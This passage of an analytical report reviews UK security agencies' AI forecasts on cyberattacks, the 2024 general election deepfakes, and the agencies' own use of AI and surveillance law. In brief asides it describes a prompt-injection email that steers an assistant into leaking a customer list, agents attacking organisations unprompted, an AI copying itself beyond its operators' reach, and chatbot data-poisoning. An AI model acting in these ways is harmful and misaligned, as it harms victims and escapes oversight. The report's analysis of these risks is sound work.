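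Press coverage made the ransomware forecast sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) told readers to expect the attack, and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) left the uncertainty out of its headline but kept it in its first sentence. A probability of 80–90% leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack will happen.

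"By 2028" could mean before the year begins, about 14 months after the review, or before it ends, about 26 months after. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries an AI model during the attack and changes its behaviour, or merely one that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. The second kind will soon be so common that the forecast could come true and people would still learn little about AI from it.

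### More flaws found, but no matching rise in attacks

The analysts' best forecast in 2025 was about software flaws. In April 2026, Jarvis said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found critical flaws that experts and older automated tools had missed for more than 20 years. In late October, governments and companies hurried to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In theory, an attacker could have used the flaws to control a web server without a password.

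In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

The analysts were less accurate about who would have this ability first. In 2024 they thought an AI could write malware that evades detection only if someone trained it on good examples of attacks, and that a few states might have enough of them. In 2025 they still expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Yet a private company announced Mythos, though states may have something as good in secret. In the 2025 assessment, the analysts gave little sense of how much would soon depend on which customers an American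 company let use its model.

Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. This supports the analysts' view, in both assessments, that AI would mainly improve existing techniques.

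The gap has several possible explanations. Software companies and researchers may have found the flaws first, since they have the code and often get early access to the best models. Criminals who can still get in with a stolen password have little need for a zero-day. Some attacks may not have been noticed yet. Horne evidently did not expect the lull to last, because he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

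The government also began using AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. One project, DROMOS, started as a four-week trial. After officials extended it to live government systems, it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The NCSC plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy. The first phase of the AI defence system that Keast-Butler announced at Bletchley Park will cost another £60 million and focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

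These projects will not reach everyone soon, which fits the 2025 forecast of a "digital divide" between organisations that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not. In the November review, the NCSC still thought defenders would keep the structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them. That is true of a bank with a large security team, but a dentist who rents appointment software and email from separate companies can change very little.

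### Why incident counts settle so little

The National Cyber Security Centre's boldest-sounding forecast of January 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. This forecast is untestable. The analysts wrote that rising volume, complexity and impact would "indicate" that attackers had learned to use AI well, but recorded attacks can also rise because of a war, a new criminal gang or better reporting.

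The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the year before. The following year it counted 80, out of 337 incidents that needed its help. The 2024 reasoning would imply that attackers learned to use AI in the first year and lost most of that ability in the second, which is implausible.

The figure of 80 is also hard to reconcile with Horne's four a week. At that rate, the NCSC would have reached 80 in 20 weeks, well before he spoke at CYBERUK in April. The agency may have changed its definition of "nationally significant", or Horne may have been using the previous year's average. Until the NCSC explains the difference, these totals are not reliable evidence that AI has made things better or worse.

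### One forecast worked through: fully automated attacks

In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". This is a good forecast to test because it concerns whether a specific kind of attack occurs.

In such an attack, software would research the victim, find a way in, move through the network and steal or destroy data without a person making any decisions. The word "advanced" excludes computer worms, which have spread without human help since the 1980s but follow fixed instructions. "Unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%.

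The closest public case came six months later, in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of important decisions in each operation.

The AISI incident of August 2026 also came close, but it differed in that nobody had told the agents to attack real organisations. Public accounts do not show that the agents carried out an advanced attack from start to finish.

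Public evidence as of December 2026 supports the forecast, though it has up to a year left to run. The analysts were right that people would stay involved. However, a company that read "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop" in May 2025 might have pictured a team of hackers at their keyboards, whereas by November a few people were approving an AI's work.

Events that forecasters call "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so a fully automated attack in 2027 would not prove the analysts incompetent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. If the analysts meant 30%, their forecast would score 0.09 without such an attack and 0.49 with one. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. Showing whether the NCSC's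 analysts are good at forecasting would take dozens of scored forecasts, and many of their judgements are too vague to score.

The forecasts also go out of date quickly. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in 2025, it grows eightfold over a two-year forecast. In June the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In early December, a month after the annual review, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

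### AI that acts on its own

The attackers in the 2024 and 2025 assessments are all people: states, criminals, activists and companies that sell hacking tools. They either use AI or attack it. For instance, a criminal might hide an instruction in an email so that a company's AI assistant reads it and sends him the customer list. The assistant does harm in that case only because a person has tricked it.

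Neither assessment gives a probability that an AI system will escape its operators' control. The analysts considered only hacking, and in 2025 they also expressly excluded influence operations. They came closest to the subject in 2024, when they defined transformative AI, which could include systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks, and assumed that no such breakthrough would come within two years.

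The 2026 annual review reflects the same thinking. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". That judgement makes sense for actors such as Russia or a ransomware gang. But McCallum had used the word "actor" for AI itself three weeks earlier, and the judgement has no obvious meaning for an AI agent that attacks a company without being told to.

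Analysts could use the yardstick for loss of control if they described an event that everyone would recognise. For example, they might estimate the chance that, before the end of 2028, an AI agent copies itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keeps running there for a week. Any estimate would be very uncertain, and they would probably have to attach low confidence to it. But the public would learn more from it about how worried the analysts were than from McCallum's "may" or Metreweli's "imminent".

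## The 2024 general election as a test of the warnings

The NCSC left influence operations out of its 2025 forecasts, but in November 2023 it made three predictions about AI and the next general election, which Britain held on 4 July 2024. None of the researchers, regulators and ministers who have since published findings concluded that AI changed the result. This does not prove the agency wrong, because it never predicted that AI would change the result.

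### What the agencies had said

In its annual review, the NCSC (2023) expected AI to "enable and enhance existing challenges". It said that people would almost certainly use language models to fabricate content, that "hyper-realistic bots" would make disinformation easier to spread, and that deepfake campaigns were likely to become more advanced before the election. A hyper-realistic bot, an account run by a program, might chat about football in a local Facebook group for weeks before mentioning a candidate.

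The agency also pointed out that British voters use pencil and paper, which greatly reduces "the chances of a cyber actor affecting the integrity of the results", as Silicon UK's *UK NCSC Warns Of Significant Threat To Critical Infrastructure* reported.

City A.M.'s *'Election bot takeover'* asked whether bots and deepfakes could "steal the next general election" and attributed this warning to the NCSC. The agency had forecast that people would use the technology, but the newspaper presented this as a forecast about who would win.

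At Stanford a month earlier, McCallum had worried that groups other than foreign intelligence services might use deepfakes to influence elections, but he too made no prediction about results.

### What politicians and researchers added

Politicians already had an example to discuss from Labour's conference in October 2023, when a social media user posted a recording in which Sir Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad. It got well over a million views, according to Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'*. Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, called it a deepfake but did not respond when fact-checkers asked what he based this on, according to Full Fact's *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool*. Labour sources also said the clip was fake, so he was probably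 right, but the public could not check his reasons.

In May 2024, just after Rishi Sunak called the election, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, told him in a letter that the government should prepare for foreign interference. According to *JCNSS calls on Prime Minister to defend the UK’s democracy* (2024), the committee published the letter because it was unclear whether the public fully understood the threats. The Record reported that members were also concerned about fake audio of public figures.

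McLoughlin's *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* cites a YouGov poll from that month in which 49% of respondents thought deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the election.

Specialists at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, were calmer in a study published on 29 May. They had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. They cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect results, but still urged Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before voting began, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024).

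### Who was supposed to respond

The government had launched the Defending Democracy Taskforce in November 2022, under the National Security Council. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *JCNSS launches inquiry on Defending Democracy with UK election expected this year* lists its aims as securing elections, protecting elected officials and countering disinformation. The security minister chairs the taskforce, and its members include ministers, police and the intelligence services.

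The Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit (JESP) coordinates preparations across government. The Cabinet Office runs it with the ministry responsible for local government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2025). During the 2024 campaign, JESP set up an Election Cell, which coordinated the response to risks including disinformation and deepfakes, as a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Campaigns* (2024).

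Only the social media company hosting a fake could decide whether to remove it. A candidate could report a false recording to the company and to their party, and a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could also refer it to the company. Jarvis (2025), in *Response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) letter*, says companies mostly dealt with such referrals quickly and constructively, but does not say how many there were. The Electoral Commission has no power over the content of campaign material, so before the vote it could only ask campaigners to be open about using generative AI, a request that Ekklesia reported.

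Candidates received plenty of advice, but some of it came late. The NCSC and two other security bodies held webinars for them in January 2024, and in May the NCSC launched a service to protect the phones of people at high risk. The Cabinet Office's guidance on AI and disinformation dates from 17 June, according to International IDEA's *United Kingdom*. That was 17 days before the vote and two weeks after the best-known fake of the campaign. The 2025 version of the UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* tells candidates to report a fake and to think before replying, because a reply may spread it further.

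It is unclear how many candidates took any of this in. Jarvis says 1,084 people attended the police's security briefings. The committee calculated that this was slightly less than a quarter of the 4,515 candidates, and some attendees may have been representatives rather than candidates. In 2025 one MP told ministers that he and a colleague, both first-time candidates in 2024, had not known the government was offering candidates protection at events.

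### The 16 cases that CETaS counted

After the vote, CETaS reported 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign. It found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell says the method was close monitoring of "open-source literature" about uses of AI in the campaign. He cites investigations by the BBC and other news organisations, so the count probably misses fakes that no journalist or researcher noticed. It also excludes anything that spread little or that nobody could confirm was AI-made.

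Both foreigners and British people made these items. Networks linked to the Russian government posted xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages to promote the Kremlin's positions to British voters. British users made deepfakes of politicians to provoke people and ran fake accounts to promote their preferred parties. Others made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said the images distressed them.

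CETaS found no conclusive evidence that any of this had a meaningful effect on the result. Stockwell gives two main reasons. There was little AI disinformation compared with older kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. And the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so few of them were undecided voters who could be won over.

One of Stockwell's cases involved no AI disinformation. The profile picture of Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, seemed to have been altered by software, so social media users claimed he did not exist. He was real, and he received online abuse over the rumour. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating conditions in which such theories spread, so warnings can do some harm themselves.

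### What the Electoral Commission and ministers found

Misleading information was common in 2024, but most of it did not require AI. In an Electoral Commission survey, 61% of respondents said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies and 52% about candidates. In the same survey, 18% did not know whether they had seen or heard a deepfake. Full Fact (2026) notes that Ofcom's research put the figure at 46%, though the two surveys may have asked the question differently.

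The Commission also found language models giving out false election information. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may lose the chance to vote, whether the error was accidental or planted by a foreign spy. In most cases the false information was removed once the Commission had identified it.

The UK government's *Electoral Commission's reports on the 2024 elections* (2025) quotes the Commission's findings that 83% of the public had high confidence in the polls and 87% thought they were free from fraud and abuse, a marked increase since 2019. Deepfakes may have had other effects, but they did not cause a general collapse of trust in the count.

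Jarvis gave the official assessment to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025. He said there had been "no major information operations or cyber incidents" and relatively low levels of attempted interference (*Oral evidence*, 2025). A Russian network called Doppelganger had promoted pro-Russian messages, without notable impact. He said the interference had not reached "the relevant thresholds" for influencing the outcome, but did not say what those thresholds were or how much of the interference had used AI.

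### A fake that fooled people

On 3 June 2024 Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, appeared on the BBC's *Politics Live*. In a version of the programme that spread on X, the presenter mentions the Labour politician Diane Abbott and a voice mutters "silly woman". Full Fact's *Clip supposedly showing Wes Streeting call Diane Abbott a ‘silly woman’* (2024) established the next day that the original contains no such remark.

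The people who spread the clip also posted misleading replies beneath it. The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* describes an account called "Murray" that posed as a BBC floor manager and vouched for the clip. Another account falsely suggested that the BBC had withdrawn the episode, which might have discouraged people from checking the original. Streeting told people to watch the original and said the clip had "only fooled the gullible". X's volunteer fact-checking service labelled the clip a fake several hours after it appeared.

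Nigel, a 64-year-old who planned to switch from the Conservatives to Labour, told the BBC he had at first believed the fake could be real. He was the sort of voter a smear might influence, but he did not say it had changed his mind.

The BBC also ran fictional accounts to see what X would recommend to different kinds of voter. "Kieran", who followed posts about civilian deaths in Gaza, received the Streeting clip and another fake. "Maryam", who was undecided and not very interested in politics, received neither. This fits Stockwell's point about audiences, though the BBC looked at only three such accounts for the story.

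At least two of the people behind the network seemed to be in their twenties or thirties and living in Britain. One account holder said they wanted to "muddy the water". McCallum was right to consider actors other than foreign intelligence services.

Streeting went on to win his constituency, Ilford North, by only 528 votes, so he would have lost if another 265 of his voters had switched to the runner-up. McLoughlin thinks the effect of the fake audio there deserves further study, since anger over Gaza partly explains the fall in Streeting's support. Nobody knows whether the fakes reduced his vote.

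The videos that X recommended to the BBC's fictional voter had tens of thousands of views and are very unlikely to have mattered nationally. If 50,000 different British voters saw a clip and one in 100 changed their vote, that would be 500 votes across 650 constituencies, or less than one each on average. A normal opinion poll could not detect an effect that small.

### A joke that some people believed

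A satirical TikTok video from June 2024 appears to show Reform UK leader Nigel Farage playing the building game Minecraft and boasting that he has found and destroyed Sunak's house. He then blows up part of Starmer's castle, and Starmer blames Sunak. The Ferret's *Claim Nigel Farage streaming Minecraft is false* explains that someone had used AI to generate the voices and alter the men's lip movements, and that a microphone from a real radio interview was still visible in the footage of Farage.

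The account that posted the series belonged to an app that makes podcasts with AI voices, according to the Guernsey Press's *Fact check* (2024). So the videos also advertised the app, which gave their makers a commercial reason to make the voices sound real.

Although the account labelled its videos as satire, The Ferret found many comments from people who seemed to believe this one. *Fact check* (Graham, 2024) reproduces a post claiming that a guest on the BBC's *Newsnight* had believed it too. But *The Impact of Disinformation*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites the Minecraft video and a fake of Streeting and says citizens had "no problem identifying the fakes".

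Comments are poor evidence for either view. Some of the people who asked "is this real?" under the Streeting clip seemed to know it was a joke, and TikTok users may have been playing along with Farage in the same way. Even those who believed the video were misled only into thinking that a politician played a video game. Europarabct reports that CETaS was nevertheless concerned that realistic satire might mislead voters. A clip that is obviously a joke on the account that made it may not look like one after someone copies it without the label.

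### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

| Forecast of November 2023 | Term and probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People will use language models to fabricate content | Almost certainly (95% or more) | Probably correct, but deliberate use is hard to prove from the text alone |
| Hyper-realistic bots will make disinformation easier to spread | None given | Fake accounts promoted parties, but public evidence does not show how realistic they were |
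| Deepfake campaigns will become more advanced | Likely (55–75%) | Some audio was convincing, while much of the video was crude |

McLoughlin found that most of the potentially harmful deepfakes were in Facebook advertisements, which were badly made financial scams. The forecasts were fairly accurate, partly because they were modest. The NCSC would have run a much greater risk of being wrong if it had predicted how many voters would see or believe a deepfake.

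### Exaggerated, deterred or hidden?

McLoughlin argued that 2024 "was not the AI election" and that the fear of AI overshadowed its more common uses, such as satire. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) similarly found that AI disinformation in that year's elections around the world was both rarer and less effective than most people had expected. This is a strong argument against those who expected AI to swing the election, but a weaker one against the NCSC, which had said only that people would use AI.

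Officials could reply that the preparations worked. In December 2023 Britain and its allies publicly exposed attempts by Russia's FSB to interfere in British politics, and Britain sanctioned two members of the hacking group responsible. Social media companies knew the government was watching. But Doppelganger and the Russian-linked Facebook pages still operated, and sanctions against Russians would not have deterred a British prankster. Unlock Democracy's *The Defending Democracy Taskforce needs to move further and faster* also says it is hard to determine how effective JESP has been.

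Jarvis pointed out that the election came earlier than most people had expected and that most did not think it would be close. Had both been different, he said, "it might have been a different story". A foreign government has little reason to spend money on a race that one party seems certain to win. The American election that November was much closer, and CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation there, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

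Finally, AI may do real harm that does not show up in election results, for example if a woman decides not to stand because of a pornographic deepfake. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) reported that CETaS saw confusion about what was authentic and warned that online harassment could have a "chilling" effect on future candidates. In the Electoral Commission's survey, 23% of candidates said they had avoided social media at least once for fear of abuse. Most of that abuse probably did not involve AI, so the figure does not measure the effect of deepfakes.

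### What one quiet election can prove

Suppose that before the campaign an official thought the threat was equally likely to be serious, with a 30% chance of a major AI operation, or slight, with a 5% chance. If no such operation occurred, the official should lower the chance that the threat was serious only from 50% to about 42%. If preparations had cut the 30% to 10% and left the 5% unchanged, the official should lower it only to about 49%.

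Deterrence would be much easier to believe if the government could show that a foreign service had planned an operation and then dropped it, or if companies published what they removed, who made it and how many people saw it before it was removed. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether officials prevented an operation or none ever existed.

Researchers would need to see what spread in private groups to find out whether the threat was exaggerated, and McLoughlin says they may struggle to reach those groups. Their access to platform data has been getting worse. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track posts. The Electoral Commission wants Britain to consider rules like the European Union's, which give approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms.

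Detecting hidden effects requires surveying the same people before and after a campaign and recording which fakes they saw. If people who saw fakes lost more trust than similar people who saw none, that would be evidence of harm even if nobody changed their vote. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* says there is still no agreed framework for measuring what foreign influence does to Britain.

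### How officials have spoken since

In March 2025 an MP asked ministers whether AI-powered disinformation was "overhyped". Baroness Jones, then the minister for online safety, did not answer directly. She talked about the Online Safety Act and a government project to get better at detecting deepfakes.

In a July letter, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) accepted Jarvis's account of the 2024 election but said it did not mean the next one would be as secure. The committee asked the Taskforce to monitor how foreign interference affects trust and participation as well as results. The request was sensible because Jarvis had been unable to tell MPs how the government was tracking the long-term effect on trust.

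McCallum was blunter in October 2025, when he said states were using AI to manipulate elections. A month later, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described how misuse had changed since 2024 to include attempts to reduce turnout, as well as "data-poisoning", in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat. Voters who have learned to distrust odd videos may still trust a chatbot's answers.

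In Parliament that December, Jarvis said he would like social media companies to do more, and that Britain had sanctioned 31 organisations and individuals over Russian information warfare since October 2024 (Hansard, *Foreign Interference Debate*, 2025). In January 2026 he told MPs that JESP would reactivate the Election Cell during election periods and that the government was testing deepfake detectors with private companies, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). On 12 March, before a minister's statement on the Taskforce, the Speaker of the Commons spoke about the abuse and intimidation of politicians, on which a cross-party group had made more than 60 recommendations (Hansard, 2026).

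The Electoral Commission began its own deepfake detection pilot in April 2026. A human analyst reviews everything the software flags, and the Commission may then ask a company to remove a serious fake. The Commission cited a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely showed a candidate withdrawing from the race. If it publishes how much material it scans and how much of that proves to be fake, researchers will be able to compare elections properly, which the 16 cases from 2024 don't allow.

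## What the agencies say about using AI themselves

Metreweli said in her Doha speech that MI6 was an early adopter of AI, and in the same speech warned of the technology's "potentially catastrophic risks". ABC News reported the claim without a date or an example, so it is unclear how early MI6 began or what it adopted. The heads of all three services warn about AI and also argue that their services need it.

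### Too much data, and rivals with fewer rules

In *Pioneering a New National Security*, its February 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ started from the volume of information, pointing out that the world's data was almost doubling every two years. If an agency's intercepts doubled every two years and its analysts could read one message in 1,000, the same number of analysts could read only one in 32,000 ten years later.

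*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, quotes Sir Andrew Parker, McCallum's predecessor as head of MI5. Parker wanted AI to make sense of "the data lives of thousands of people" in close to real time.

The agencies also argue that their rivals will use AI whatever Britain does. Babuta and colleagues thought the most capable hostile states were probably already developing AI for attacks, and noted that laws like Britain's did not restrict them. This is a strong argument for defensive tools, such as software that spots deepfakes or new malware, but a weaker one for searching large files about ordinary people, because a Russian hacker's use of AI does not make those files more revealing.

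GCHQ responded to worries about machines making decisions with "augmented intelligence", in which AI gathers information and highlights what looks important, and an analyst decides what to do. The agency thought AI was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted" with independent decisions about people. The word "yet" limits this judgement to the software of 2021, so GCHQ could revise it. The agency also made an exception for cyber defence, because a firewall is not much use if a person has to approve each block. The AI cyber shield that Keast-Butler confirmed in 2026 could take that exception much further.

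### What each service has disclosed

Most of the examples in GCHQ's paper are things AI could do, such as follow payments through a people-trafficking network, find the troll farm behind a set of fake accounts, or sort images of child abuse so that analysts see fewer of them. By May 2026 Keast-Butler was describing actual use, though in general terms. According to CyberScoop, she said GCHQ was embedding AI in its operations "responsibly and ethically".

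In 2022, McCallum mentioned MI5's partnership with the Alan Turing Institute on data analysis. In 2025, he described MI5's searches of images and messages, but did not say how often they miss something or pick out the wrong person.

MI6's clearest statement came in a *Financial Times* article of September 2024, *Intelligence Partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead in an uncertain world*. Burns and Moore (2024) said their services were using generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information "in a sea of data". The services were also training AI to "red team" their operations by playing the enemy to find weaknesses. For example, a model might search the phone and travel records from an officer's trip to Vienna to check whether a hostile service could work out whom she met.

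The two men wrote as "we", so readers can't tell how much of this work was MI6's and how much was the CIA's. They also did not explain how officers check the results. A good summary saves an officer an hour, but if a report says a colonel denied ordering an attack and the summary leaves out the denial, the officer may miss the mistake because she never opens the original.

Researchers at the Turing Institute's CETaS later studied AI in intelligence analysis for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions* reports that they think senior decision makers should treat AI as a valuable tool, though the headline adds that it "carries risk". CETaS's director, Alexander Babuta, who was also the RUSI study's lead author, called AI "a critical tool" for analysts.

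GCHQ commissioned both studies and had supported the creation of the Turing Institute in 2015. Babuta and colleagues based the RUSI study mainly on confidential interviews. They removed some sensitive content after consulting their partners, but said the removals did not affect their findings. The study gave little support to the idea that AI could predict who would become a terrorist.

### Ranking leads in a terrorism investigation

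After the attacks in London and Manchester in 2017, MI5 and the police wanted to use data better, partly to notice when a "closed subject of interest", someone they had investigated but were no longer investigating, became dangerous again. The Manchester bomber, Salman Abedi, was a closed subject. Lord Anderson, who reviewed the attacks for the government, reported that a data search had already picked out Abedi for another look, but the meeting to consider the results was due nine days after he killed 22 people.

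MI5 has not published how its systems work, but it could combine the methods that Babuta and colleagues describe to identify, for example, which of 20,000 closed subjects deserve another look. The software would gather the records it may lawfully search, transcribe and translate recorded speech, and link "Dan" in one file to a phone number in another that belongs to the same man.

The software then looks for warning signs. An attempt to get a gun might add a lot to Dan's score, while a sudden break with his friends might add a little. Analysts can choose these signs, or a model can learn them from past cases. The software adds up the points and ranks people by their totals, with the highest first.

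An analyst opens Dan's file, sees which records produced his score and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new interest in clay pigeon shooting. If she can't find one, she passes the case to an investigator, who may apply for a warrant to listen to Dan's calls.

### Why an accurate model raises so many false alarms

Suppose ten of the 20,000 closed subjects are planning an attack, and the model flags 90% of plotters and 5% of everyone else. It will flag nine of the plotters and about 1,000 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags will be a plotter.

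The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the proportion of plotters in the group, *s* is the proportion of plotters the model catches, and *f* is the proportion of innocent people it flags. When *p* is tiny, the innocent people flagged can greatly outnumber the plotters flagged, even if *f* is small. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the model could flag only about one in every 2,200 innocent people.

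The list would still be useful for deciding where to start. If analysts picked 1,009 of the 20,000 files at random, they would find half a plotter on average, compared with nine on the model's list. Analysts can narrow the model's list by checking other evidence. The table assumes that each new check is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are independent of those made by earlier checks.

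| Stage | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05% |
| After one check | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After two checks | 8.1 | About 50 | 14% |
| After three checks | 7.3 | About 2.5 | 74% |

In practice the mistakes often have a common cause. A journalist who covers extremism may have suspicious browsing, contacts and travel, all for the same innocent reason, and so be flagged by every check. The extra checks also miss nearly three of the ten plotters.

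Searching a whole country for plotters is much harder. If 100 of 55 million adults were plotters, a model that flagged 99% of them and only 1% of everyone else would still produce about 550,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 5,600 would be correct.

Rarity also makes it hard to build such a model or find out how accurate it is. Past terrorists varied widely in background, behaviour and motive, and Babuta and colleagues found no consistent profile for a model to learn. If a model identified 18 of 20 past plotters in a test, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%.

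Babuta and colleagues concluded that it was "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI that predicts what individuals will do, for instance to assess terrorism risk. They supported using it to collect information and flag items for an analyst to read. A ranked list falls between these uses. It is a filing aid if it only sets the order in which analysts open files, but it becomes the kind of prediction the researchers advised against once MI5 treats a high score as evidence against someone.

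### What the human never sees

An analyst may have the final say on every file she opens, but if she only has time for 200, the software's ranking in effect determines which ones she sees. Babuta and colleagues warned that a system could screen out important context about a person because it had not been statistically significant in past cases. A promise to keep a human in charge does little to prevent an attack if the software ranks the plotter too low for an analyst to reach his file.

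The analyst may also stop paying attention after opening 100 files and finding nothing, or trust a high score because she can't see what is wrong with it. GCHQ acknowledged that it can be hard or impossible to understand how a deep learning system, built from many layers of artificial neurons, reached its answer. The agency wanted to show analysts each system's margin of error in non-technical terms.

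A model can also treat groups unfairly in ways its average error rate doesn't show. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of 15,000 people from one ethnic group and 11% of 5,000 from another. The overall rate is still 5%, but the smaller group accounts for 550 of the 1,000 false alarms. GCHQ discussed this kind of bias in some detail and promised to check its models for it. It also noted that models can become less accurate as the world changes, so a model that passes its first test needs testing again.

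### Large files about people of no interest

An agency may search bulk personal datasets to rank leads. These are large files mostly about people of no interest to it, such as the electoral roll. If MI5 knows only that a suspect is called Daniel and lives on a certain street, it could find his surname on the roll, which also lists millions of other voters.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency normally needs a warrant to keep and examine such a file. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge (a Judicial Commissioner) must approve it. Lawyers call this the double lock. A class warrant covers a type of dataset, such as travel records, while a specific warrant covers a single dataset. If the file includes health records, the minister must also find the case for using it "exceptional and compelling".

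IPCO, which oversees these powers, published its latest figures in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Commissioners considered 159 applications for dataset warrants in 2024 and refused one. The figures don't show how many people were in the datasets or how many datasets the agencies searched with AI.

### The 2024 amendment and the case for training data

The agencies thought these rules were too burdensome for information that anyone could obtain. Verdict, citing *The Guardian*, reported that they were lobbying for lighter rules on AI. The Home Office had already asked Lord Anderson to review the 2016 Act, and his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) prepared the way for an amendment.

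For example, to teach software to recognise a rifle in a photograph, a developer needs thousands of pictures with and without rifles, and many of them will show people. A company can download a public collection of such pictures in an afternoon, but a developer at GCHQ might have had to wait for a minister and a judge to approve the same download.

Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act in April 2024, and most of it came into force that October. The Act created a lighter system for datasets in which people have a "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". A Judicial Commissioner can approve a single dataset or a whole category. Once a commissioner has approved a category, the agency's definition of it determines which datasets the agency can add without asking a judge each time. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) raised concerns about the definitions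 in some draft categories that the agencies showed it shortly before the law took effect.

The government's draft guidance also suggested that the purpose of using the data could help show whether people expected privacy, and gave building and testing machine learning models as an example. IPCO agreed that the purpose was relevant but thought it "might actually suggest the contrary". Suppose an agency has a million holiday photographs from public websites. The people in them may not much mind if it uses them to train software that recognises rifles, but they might mind a lot if the software recognises faces.

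The Act also covers datasets that an agency searches on someone else's computers without keeping a copy. The double lock still applies, but these searches are difficult to inspect. If an MI5 officer searches a travel company's records for a suspected spy and the company logs the search, its staff could discover the suspect's name. MI5 therefore has a good reason to avoid leaving a log, but inspectors may then have no record to check.

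### The objections of privacy groups

Campaigners including Liberty and Privacy International opposed the new category while the bill was before Parliament. They argued that people can have a right to privacy even in information that others can see. A man who writes about his depression on an open forum knows strangers may read it, but he probably doesn't expect an intelligence agency to store it with ten million other posts and search them all.

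The agencies' supporters reply that AI can protect privacy because fewer people have to read the data. If software discards 9,990 of 10,000 messages, an analyst reads only ten. Critics say the intrusion lies in collecting and processing the messages, whether a person or software reads them. Babuta and colleagues reported both views and added that AI could let agencies process material they would previously have lacked the staff to read.

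They also quoted IPCO's technology advisers, who thought the intrusion from keeping data was "not a fixed impact" because it depended on what else an agency could combine the data with. A list of phone numbers reveals little by itself, but with location records and a good model, it might reveal who is having an affair. An approval that made sense when the agency collected the list might not five years later. GCHQ said in 2021 that it assessed the intrusion both when it trained AI on operational data and when it used the finished software.

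about:intel, a website on intelligence and surveillance, praised GCHQ's openness but criticised its paper for offering vague ethics in place of a concrete approach based on human rights. This is a little harsh, because GCHQ did describe the legal tests of necessity and proportionality that it has to meet. But the paper's wider promises, such as fairness and empowerment, would not give someone whom a model had wrongly flagged much to take to a court.

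### What the Commissioner has found

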